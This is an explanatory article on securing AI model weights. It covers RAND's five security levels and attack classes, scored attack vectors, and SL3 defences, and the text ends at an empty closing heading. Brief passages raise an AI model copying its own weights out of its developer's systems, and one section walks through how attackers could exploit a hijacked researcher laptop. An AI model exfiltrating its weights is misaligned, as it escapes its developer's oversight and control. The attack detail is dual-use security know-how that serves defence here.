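# Protecting AI model weights from theft: how security levels are defined and matched to what a model can do

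## What model weights are and why their theft defeats other safeguards

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers that its developer sets by training it. A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude is a very long calculation that turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with billions of weights, layer after layer, and turns the result into a likely next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over enormous quantities of text, until the calculation gives good answers. Everything the model can do, from translation to chemistry, depends on the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

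The standard reference on protecting model weights comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024), whose team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry and sorted protection into five levels. RAND put the size of a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time, in the terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes. RAND's team counted this size as a help to the defender, since a transfer that large is easier to notice and block than a small one, though two terabytes also fit on a portable drive.

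A developer can't keep a model's weights locked away, because it has to use them. The machines that train the model save its weights at intervals, so several versions exist before outsiders know about the model. Researchers load copies to test and modify. Employees use the model for their own work, sometimes in unreleased versions. The public service usually needs the most copies, because the developer has to load the weights on many servers, often in several data centres and sometimes on a cloud company's machines. Customers expect the service to be online at all times, which, as RAND points out, limits how far a developer can isolate those servers. Some developers also install models on the premises of customers, such as banks or government agencies, that will not send their data elsewhere. Each of these places has its own staff, software and entrances to secure.

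Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of the weights out of the systems where the developer keeps them. A hacker could do it remotely, an employee could do it with a portable drive, and in principle an AI model with enough access to the developer's systems could do it too. The field worries most about states. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security needs, and they put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first.

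### What happens to each safeguard

A safeguard is anything a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model. When a model is hosted, people can reach it only through someone else's servers, and most of its safeguards are software and staff procedures that stand between the user and the weights. These are separate from the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them.

Filters are the clearest example of a safeguard that theft defeats. An input filter is a program, often a smaller AI model, that checks each request before the main model processes it and blocks, say, a request for help with a nerve agent. An output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Neither filter is part of the weights file, so a thief who runs the model on other machines would face no filters unless he rebuilt them himself.

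Theft also defeats monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 contributors, lists what a host can monitor: the requests, the answers, the model's internal computations, and the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The host can log what it finds, flag odd activity or shut the system down. All of this depends on traffic passing through the host's machines, so it doesn't work on a thief who runs the model elsewhere.

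A developer can ban only people who use its model through an account it controls. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that people had used the model in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could not have responded this way if those people had been running a stolen copy, because it could not have seen their conversations or cut off their access.

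A developer can also withdraw or repair a model when someone discovers a dangerous ability or flaw after release. On a hosted service, the developer replaces the weights on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. It cannot withdraw or repair a stolen copy.

Refusal training is different because it changes the weights themselves. The developer trains the model on examples in which it declines dangerous requests, so every copy, including a stolen one, has this training. But a thief can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

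The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who runs one is in the same position as a thief, because the model is on their own hardware and no host monitors its use. Bengio and colleagues found that such users can retrain the model for harmful purposes or reverse its safety training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, said that every open-weight model has a version with the refusals stripped out. He sells protection against such misuse, and "every" is a strong word, but his claim fits what CBS News found on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where a search for the usual name of such versions returned more than 8,000 results.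 Many of those are presumably variants of the same few models, but the practice is plainly routine.

Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better, because the model never learns it and a thief has less to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used techniques of this kind in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that deliberately harmful retraining did not bring them up to its thresholds for high capability. This approach makes theft matter less by making the model less capable in the dangerous field, so it is not much help when legitimate biologists or security engineers are paying for the same knowledge. It is also still hard to measure how well such protections would withstand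 a determined attacker.

Attackers still get past the safeguards of hosted models at a high rate, as Bengio and colleagues show from the developers' own figures. But a successful attack on a hosted model leaves a trace, and the developer can fix the weakness. Theft may also make the hosted model harder to defend. Attackers may already be able to use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a thief with the exact weights of a hosted model could presumably do better by rehearsing attacks in private before trying them on the public service.

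### What a thief still needs, and what theft saves

RAND's team named two things that a thief needs besides the weights: computing power and the model's architecture.

The computing power is for running the finished model (inference), not training it. RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes (about four to every three words). A thief would probably pay slightly more, since a commercial service keeps costs down by handling many users at once. The thief would also need enough chips to hold the model in memory. For a two-terabyte model, that takes at least 25 chips of 80 gigabytes, a common size when RAND wrote. A hobbyist would struggle to assemble that many, but a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state would not, and cloud providers rent such machines by the hour.

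A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. A thief needs the architecture to use the weights, but keeping it secret offers little protection. An engineer can memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from how the weights are arranged. RAND's team judged the architecture harder to secure than the weights, which is one reason they concentrated on the weights.

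What the thief avoids is nearly everything that made the model expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put leading models in the hundreds of millions. On top of that come the training data and the accumulated improvements in method, which money alone does not quickly buy. At RAND's price for inference, the training cost of GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The weights condense all the spending into one file, and a rival or a criminal who could never have produced the file can afford to use it. (A rival can also train a model to imitate another's answers, which requires no theft of weights, but that gives an approximation and takes further training.)

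### Why the loss is permanent

When someone steals model weights, the developer still has its copy, but the thief now has one too and can make more for almost nothing. Changing passwords afterwards protects only the copies the developer still holds.

Criminals now break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the AI models they find there. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some victims before the access was revoked. This kind of theft ends when someone cancels the credentials, and until then the model still runs on its host's machines, behind whatever filters the host has in place. Theft of the weights themselves is harder to contain because no one can revoke a copied file, and the thief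 can run the model without the host's filters.

If a thief publishes the weights, hosting sites can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual users. Takedowns don't stop anyone who has already saved a copy or knows where to find one. If the thief keeps the weights secret, the developer has no link to remove and may see no sign of the theft.

### The record of leaks and thefts

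RAND's team counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The first was LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared in February 2023 with researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for public download. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, which appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access.

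As far as anyone has established, neither leak involved breaking into the developer's own systems. The weights got out through people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with them, so any account of the problem should include copies held outside the developer. The two cases are good evidence that a leak is irreversible, but much weaker evidence about the harm that follows. LLaMA was a raw model with no refusal training to remove, and both companies were soon publishing weights on purpose, so the leaks largely brought forward what would have happened anyway.

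As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

That finding now needs a qualification. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly published models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer David (2026), reports that the company at first said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. On 9 November, after outside investigators had examined its systems, the company announced that the intruder had reached secrets (passwords and keys), datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*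 (2026) quotes the company's wording as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". In a second incident, on 24 October, an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud company that hosted them.

So criminals reached parts of some customers' models. It is less clear whether they got a working model, since an incomplete set of weights may well be useless. Much of what Fireworks holds is probably public already, because it deals in open models. The weights were not a frontier developer's private weights, and no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights by December 2026.

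The clean record is some evidence against large, careless thefts, but only weak evidence against quiet ones. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim would have commercial reasons to do the same. Fireworks took a month to move from "no evidence" to a partial confirmation, even though the intruder was a financially motivated gang, a kind that tends to make itself noticed.

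### Why the other safeguards depend on security

Many developers have published frontier safety policies, which link what their models can do to the safeguards and security they will apply. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes due. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out this ability through testing.

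A developer may decide that releasing a dangerous model is acceptable because people can use it only through filters and monitoring that stop most of the harm. This reasoning holds only while the developer has the only copies of the weights. If safeguards let through a share *s* of the harm that an unprotected model would do, and the chance of the weights being stolen and spread is *p*, then the expected harm, as a fraction of the unprotected case, is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. With made-up values of 5% for *p* and 10% for *s*, it is 14.5%. Making the safeguards ten times better, so that *s* is 1%, reduces it to about 6%, most of which is due to theft. Even perfect safeguards would leave 5%, because they don't reduce the chance of theft.

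This calculation is crude because it assumes that every thief would release the model publicly. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep it for its own use, which is a different danger and could be smaller or larger. Whatever the exact numbers, theft leaves a minimum level of risk that filters cannot remove, so as a developer's filters improve, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

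Keeping a model unreleased doesn't prevent theft either. The weights exist from the first weeks of training, long before there is a public service to filter, and they remain on the developer's machines even if it decides the model is too dangerous to release. A developer can add a filter to a running service fairly quickly once it finds a dangerous ability. Some security measures are quick too, but Bengio and colleagues expect that securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would take years. A developer that starts this work only once it has a dangerous model would therefore have the weights well before it has the protection.

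## How the five security levels are defined

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. A hobbyist is fairly easy to keep out, but a foreign intelligence service may be impossible to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) therefore bases its security levels on the attackers. It describes five classes of attack, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and gives each class a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

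Fixed levels have become somewhat less common in computer security. General frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now tend to let each organisation set its own requirements. That suits a company whose security failures mostly hurt itself. RAND's team pointed out that organisations can then disagree widely about what security is adequate, which matters more when the theft of a model could harm outsiders.

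The team first defined the classes of attack and listed the routes an attacker could take to the weights. They then worked with experts to estimate how likely each class was to succeed by each route, and used the estimates to sort protective measures into levels. Of the 32 experts, fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two were specialists in insider threats.

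### The five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. It defines each one by the people, time and money an operation has, and by what the attackers already have when they start.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
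| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less expertise and money | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
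| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and more, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 | The handful of operations that the most capable states most want to succeed |

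Each OC class covers operations up to roughly the strength described and includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

Because the classes describe operations, the same attacker can appear in several of them. A capable criminal group is running an OC2 operation when it attacks thousands of companies at once and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. For scale, RAND's team cited a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. So whether a state's attack is OC4 or OC5 may depend more on how much the state wants the model than on which state it is.

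The budgets cover only the operation itself. OC4's $10 million is $100,000 each for 100 people working for a year, which is not much more than their pay. Most of a state's strength lies in what it already owns, so the team warned against judging a system's security by the price of breaking into it. An exploit that can take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little.

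The steps between classes are also wide, particularly from OC4 to OC5, where the budget rises a hundredfold. An operation with 300 people and $100 million falls between the two. The team described the classes as thresholds along a continuum and advised readers to pick the one that best fit the threat they had in mind, then adjust from there.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

The team listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to advance towards the weights. They included a vector if it had a documented success in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to successes that never became public.

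The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, obtaining someone's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a less secure copy of the same file. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as writing a prompt that makes the server run code or reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are non-trivial access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and having a spy apply for a job.

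Attackers don't always need sophisticated methods to run unauthorised code. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked organisations through flaws that dated from 2010 to 2012, because the victims had never installed the updates. More sophisticated attacks use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. People reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic. Attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND's team expected capable attackers to hold several at any one time. Attackers have even got spyware onto the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software.

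The first of the two intrusions at Fireworks AI falls under credentials and the second under suppliers. Physical attacks can also be cheap. Anyone can buy a USB cable for about $180 that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

Real operations usually combine attack vectors. In Operation Aurora, which exposed trade secrets of Google and other American companies, the attackers used social engineering (tricking people into giving access) by sending deceptive messages to chosen targets, and so got unauthorised code running inside the companies' systems.

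The list probably understates the danger from states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list of known attacks will miss some methods. The team also assumed that any state trying to steal the weights is a foreign one. The scores below therefore understate the difficulty for a developer whose own government wants the weights and is willing to use its domestic powers to get them.

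### How the experts scored the vectors

The team gave every vector a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class of attack. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

Each score was for a single operation against an average technology company with the widely available protections of SL1. If the vector consisted of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. The attackers had to be willing to take the risk as well as able to carry out the attack. If a class contained different kinds of attacker, the score was for the kind that was best at that vector.

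An attack counted as a success if it got the attacker closer to the weights, which is much less than stealing them. This explains why amateurs get a 3 for social engineering against a company with SL1 protection, although SL1 is supposed to stop amateurs. If a theft takes three separate successes, each with a 50% chance, the whole attempt works only one time in eight. This argument for SL1 is rough, since an attacker who fails at one step can try another way, and the team thought SL1 reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

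The scores are a rounded summary of expert opinion. The team collected estimates, showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the team looked for the centre of the group's views instead of calculating an average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score may reflect agreement or just a lack of interest. The team overruled an expert only when the historical record contradicted them, such as when an expert called a vector infeasible for attackers who had already used it.

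These are RAND's scores for seven of the vectors. The last column gives the level that follows from them under the team's rule for assigning measures.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
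| Digital access to networks cut off from the outside | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

### From score to level

Measures against an attack vector start at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, so SL1 and SL2 need no measures against it. It scores 4 for OC3, so SL3 requires measures such as a programme for spotting employees who may be a threat. SL4 and SL5 require them too, because each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

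Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's timing or electromagnetic emissions, score 1 below OC4 and 2 at OC4. SL4 is the first level that includes protection against them.

The cut-off classes a vector with a 15% chance of success as infeasible, though few companies would accept that chance of someone advancing towards their most valuable file, and repeated attempts raise the chance further.

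The rule adds ten of the 38 vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. (The team's text mentions eight vectors that are beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. By their own scores, there are nine if military takeover counts.) The most vectors become realistic at SL3, including bribery, extortion, eavesdropping and direct physical access.

SL5 is harder to explain this way. The only new vector is military takeover, yet SL5 adds a long list of measures, most of which would do nothing against an army. Between OC4 and OC5, attackers mainly get better at vectors they already had. For example, their scores for reaching a network cut off from the outside and for an armed break-in both rise from 2 to 4. A defence that works against a 2 may well fail against a 4, but the rule depends only on whether the score is above 1.

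Besides applying the rule, the team considered how measures work together and how many independent layers a system needs in case one fails, and they revised the lists through repeated rounds of comment. This is sensible, but it means the contents of SL5 depend far more on expert judgement than on the scores.

### The definitions

RAND defines each level as a system with a certain ability:

- SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
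- SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" by attackers who carry out "moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" (OC2).
- SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4).
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5).

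The first four levels each require that the defence will likely hold, although the team never put a percentage on "likely". SL5 requires only that someone could reasonably argue that the system would stop most operations by the most capable states. A developer could therefore reasonably claim to have reached SL5 and still lose its weights to a determined state, so SL5 does not mean "safe from the most capable states".

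"Most" matters too. SL2, SL4 and SL5 allow for some operations of the relevant class to get through.

Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that the team estimated to be the minimum for meeting the security objective that defines the level. A company could implement everything on the list badly and miss the objective, or it could meet the objective with different measures. The team said that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

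### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. These levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and the attacks they defend against are common enough that professionals have seen many of them. The experts disagreed about the details of SL3. Some wanted the whole level slightly stricter or looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

Experts disagreed about whether SL4 and SL5 are necessary or achievable. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, which would make much of SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. At the other, some thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to achieve.

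The experts' scores show a similar pattern, varying little for ordinary hacking but a great deal for physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and wiretaps. Experts disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. Most agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were, and that insiders were a serious risk.

The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would slow research or change a company's culture. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. As a partial solution, the team proposed letting people work through restricted software that makes the weights hard to copy, so that fewer people need direct access.

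*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, suggests that professional background also plays a part. It applied the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, drawing on 20 experts and a workshop in May 2025. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as rooms shielded against electromagnetic leaks, were necessary or worth the money. Those from intelligence mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of secret operations that the others have never seen, or they may rate these threats highly because they have spent their careers on them. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because most of the evidence that would settle it is classified.

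Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attack classes and the five level definitions unchanged. They renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel set for know-how, and noted that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on one and level 2 on the other. The scale has therefore gone two years without revision, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because two of the study's six authors were on the 2024 team and the study was meant to extend the framework.

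### Insiders and gangs on a single scale

A single scale from 1 to 5 ranks attackers as if they differed mainly in strength. This seems least accurate at OC3, which groups a gang of ten professional hackers who have $1 million but no access with a senior researcher who has no hacking skills but can already open the files. The researcher doesn't need to find a way in, as the gang does, but has to get something out unnoticed.

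RAND grouped criminal gangs and insiders in OC3 because a solid defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. The measures against each only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. Each score describes whichever attacker in the class is best at that attack vector, so the OC3 column in effect describes one attacker with the gang's tools and the insider's access. A gang that bribes an employee comes close to this combination.

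The drawback is that two companies at the same level may need to fix completely different things. A developer with excellent defences against criminal hackers but weak ones against its own staff has not reached SL3, and neither has a developer with the opposite problem. Both might be at SL2. SL2 itself does not cover insiders, even though the team called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

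The scale also doesn't clearly cover an AI model that copies its own weights. The classes are defined by the number of people, the time and the money involved in an attack. Their examples include disgruntled employees, but not a model that has an insider's access because it already runs on the developer's machines.

Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose an attacker could reach the weights by hacking or by bribery, each with an independent 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If the developer spends everything on software defences and cuts the chance of a successful hack to 4%, the total falls only to about 42%, and even perfect software defences would leave the 40% chance of successful bribery. Halving both chances to 20% would lower the total to 36%.

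For this reason, a developer's security level is the lowest level it meets across all the relevant attack vectors, not the average. A developer with an SL4 network and SL2 checks on its staff has SL2 security. RAND's team generally advised developers to put effective versions of one level's measures in place before paying for the next. They made an exception for a developer that needs to move up several levels within a few years, which may have to start on the higher-level measures that take longest while still finishing the lower levels.

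## What a developer must do to reach level 3

SL3 builds on SL1 and SL2, which mostly require what well-run technology companies already do. At SL1, the developer encrypts the weights, lets only certain groups of employees open them, and logs who does. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, usually a text message or an app. RAND advised companies at this level to buy standard security products, because a company that writes its own is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

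SL2 requires the developer to keep the weights only on servers, not on laptops, and to either block stray copies or regularly search its network for them. The developer stores the encryption keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases a key only to someone who has proved who they are. Staff who work with the weights log in with a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in and tap. This protects against fake login pages, which can collect a password or a texted code but get nothing useful from a hardware key. The developer also records all of this activity in a log that nobody can edit.

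Several SL3 measures are stricter versions of what the lower levels already require:

| Measure | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates on staff devices | Within two weeks | Within seven days | Within two days if critical |
| Where the weights are | Mostly in cloud data centres | Only on servers | In a few central places, on dedicated machines |
| Who can reach them | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Up to 100 people with limited output, 50 in an isolated room, 20 who can make copies |
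| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Review and trial attack by an accredited outside firm | Continuous trial attacks, plus an elite outside team |
| Security team | May be one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |

### A hijacked laptop at SL2

A criminal group could take over the laptop of a researcher who fine-tunes a frontier model. Something similar happened at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, where attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer more than two years after the program's maker had released a fix. SL3 requires updates to be installed within two days, which would remove such a flaw from a work device, but a capable gang may have a zero-day, a flaw that has no update yet.

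Once they control the laptop, the criminals can read what the researcher types and do anything she can do while logged in. SL2 forbids keeping the weights on the laptop, but it lets the development team, which includes her, open them on the server. The criminals can't copy her hardware key, so they wait until she taps it and then use her session. The system requires another tap for each sensitive action, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last tap. This slows the criminals down, but she taps the key many times a day, so they get many chances.

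Encryption doesn't help at this point, because the server decrypts the file for an employee who is allowed to read it. The criminals still have to move terabytes of data out of the company, and the on-call team may notice. But SL2 only requires that someone can review the log, not that anyone monitors it in real time, so the log may mainly help explain the theft afterwards. SL2 is not designed to stop an OC3 attacker like this gang.

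A server cannot distinguish a hijacked laptop from one used by a researcher who has decided to steal the model. RAND's team therefore expected SL3's defences against insiders, which assume that someone with a valid login may be hostile, to work against criminals posing as insiders too.

### Using the weights without reading them

At SL3, researchers cannot read the weights directly in their everyday work, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They use the model through restricted interfaces instead. RAND described three designs, and every copy of the weights must be behind at least one of them.

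One design keeps the weights on a server and gives users access to the model through a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. The function for the public service accepts text and returns text. Trusted researchers who fine-tune the model get two more. One runs their inputs through the model and returns the results from its last layer. The other accepts corrections to those results and traces them back through the model to the inputs.

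Reviewing these functions takes skill, because even one that looks harmless can leak weights. If a function returns a single weight on request, a thief can call it repeatedly to collect them all. Researchers also can't be free to use any loss function, the formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are during training, because they could write formulas whose scores reveal the weights.

Another design lets researchers run any code on the server but limits how much data comes out. RAND's team suggested allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, which is a thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

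The last is an isolated room. Engineers can handle the weights freely there, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

The criminals on the researcher's laptop can use the model through the reviewed functions, but those functions don't let them copy the weights. If she has an output allowance, they can use it up. If she works in the isolated room, her laptop stays outside, so they would need her help in person. They can still steal her emails, notes and research code, so SL3 for weights may do little to protect the know-how behind the model.

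The code behind these interfaces should be short and use as little outside software as possible, to reduce the attack surface (everything an attacker could try to break in through). RAND's team quoted the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, a developer should assume that any large, complicated program has a flaw that someone will find.

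Much of the burden falls on researchers, because many common tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers) read the weights directly. A developer has to rebuild these tools or move the work into the isolated room.

An interface protects only the copy of the weights behind it, so an attacker could bypass it by stealing a forgotten copy stored elsewhere. At SL3, employees can't make copies for themselves. If the company needs one for a new data centre, several people have to approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys don't run less secure programs, and the developer doesn't share them with a cloud provider's other customers. Otherwise an attacker could break into a weaker program on the same machine, or rent space on it, and try to reach the weights from there.

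### Approval and monitoring

If the interface prevents the criminals from extracting the weights, they could try to change its code, and a few added lines might be enough. SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, so controlling one laptop isn't sufficient. RAND's team stressed that nobody should be able to get around this rule, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. Criminals who had hijacked two laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other, but security staff also have to review sensitive actions before they take effect.

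At SL3, the developer monitors for attacks in real time. Software checks for sudden increases in outgoing data, unusually long connections and model outputs that aren't readable text, and staff review a sample of the activity by hand. The developer also regularly compares the software that guards the weights with a protected reference copy to detect tampering.

The developer must also monitor the public service for attempts to reconstruct or imitate the model from its answers. An attacker may spread queries over many short sessions or fake accounts to avoid detection. SL3 therefore requires the developer to add up activity for each user and across all users, and to limit how fast any one login can query the model.

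The developer also sets up honeypots, which are traps that look valuable to an intruder. One might be a fake weights file on a poorly protected server that no employee has access to. If anyone opens the file, the security team gets an alert. Honeypots are in the SL3 benchmark even though many of RAND's experts thought they didn't work.

### Staff, suppliers and buildings

An insider programme has to deal with people who don't know they are helping a thief. RAND pointed out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a recruiter posing as someone who wants to slow it down, and another might be paid to try a "demo product". A recruiter can also persuade someone to copy one unimportant file, then threaten to report them unless they copy more.

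SL3 requires background checks on all employees. Those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems also go through extensive screening every six months. The developer tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it doesn't show that such reports are accurate, because the figure leaves out everyone who behaved oddly and stole nothing.

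Screening will probably miss a loyal employee who has been tricked. The interfaces and the second approval still apply to that employee, so they are arguably the more important protection against insiders.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers, as in the second intrusion at Fireworks AI. In 2013, criminals entered the network of the American retailer Target with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. The developer must also buy its hardware from companies it has vetted, keep an inventory of all the software on its devices and prevent outside services from accessing the weights.

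Anyone entering the data centre from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints. Guards look for intruders about once an hour, and staff search for planted devices, such as rigged USB cables, about once a month.

Wherever possible, the developer enforces its rules with software rather than relying on staff to remember them. For example, it disables USB ports instead of telling people not to plug things in. RAND's example of human error is the millions of emails meant for the US military that went to Mali's .ml domain because people left the "i" out of .mil.

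### Outside testers and a second layer

At SL3, the developer hires an elite outside team to try to steal the weights. RAND's researchers had in mind people with experience at places like Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer gives the team its system designs, its source code, and enough money for complicated attacks. It also gives them an employee's login, so they start with the same access as the criminals on the researcher's laptop. This makes the test harder for the developer to pass, and more realistic for SL3, than an attack from outside.

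The developer must also have two independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely. One could be the reviewed interface, and the other could be a limit on data leaving the network. If the criminals had a zero-day that broke the interface, the limit would still protect the weights. But if both layers ran on the same operating system, they wouldn't be independent, because one flaw in it might defeat both. Testers therefore attack each layer separately. If either one fails, the system fails the test, even if the other would have stopped the theft.

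### Anthropic's measures in May 2025

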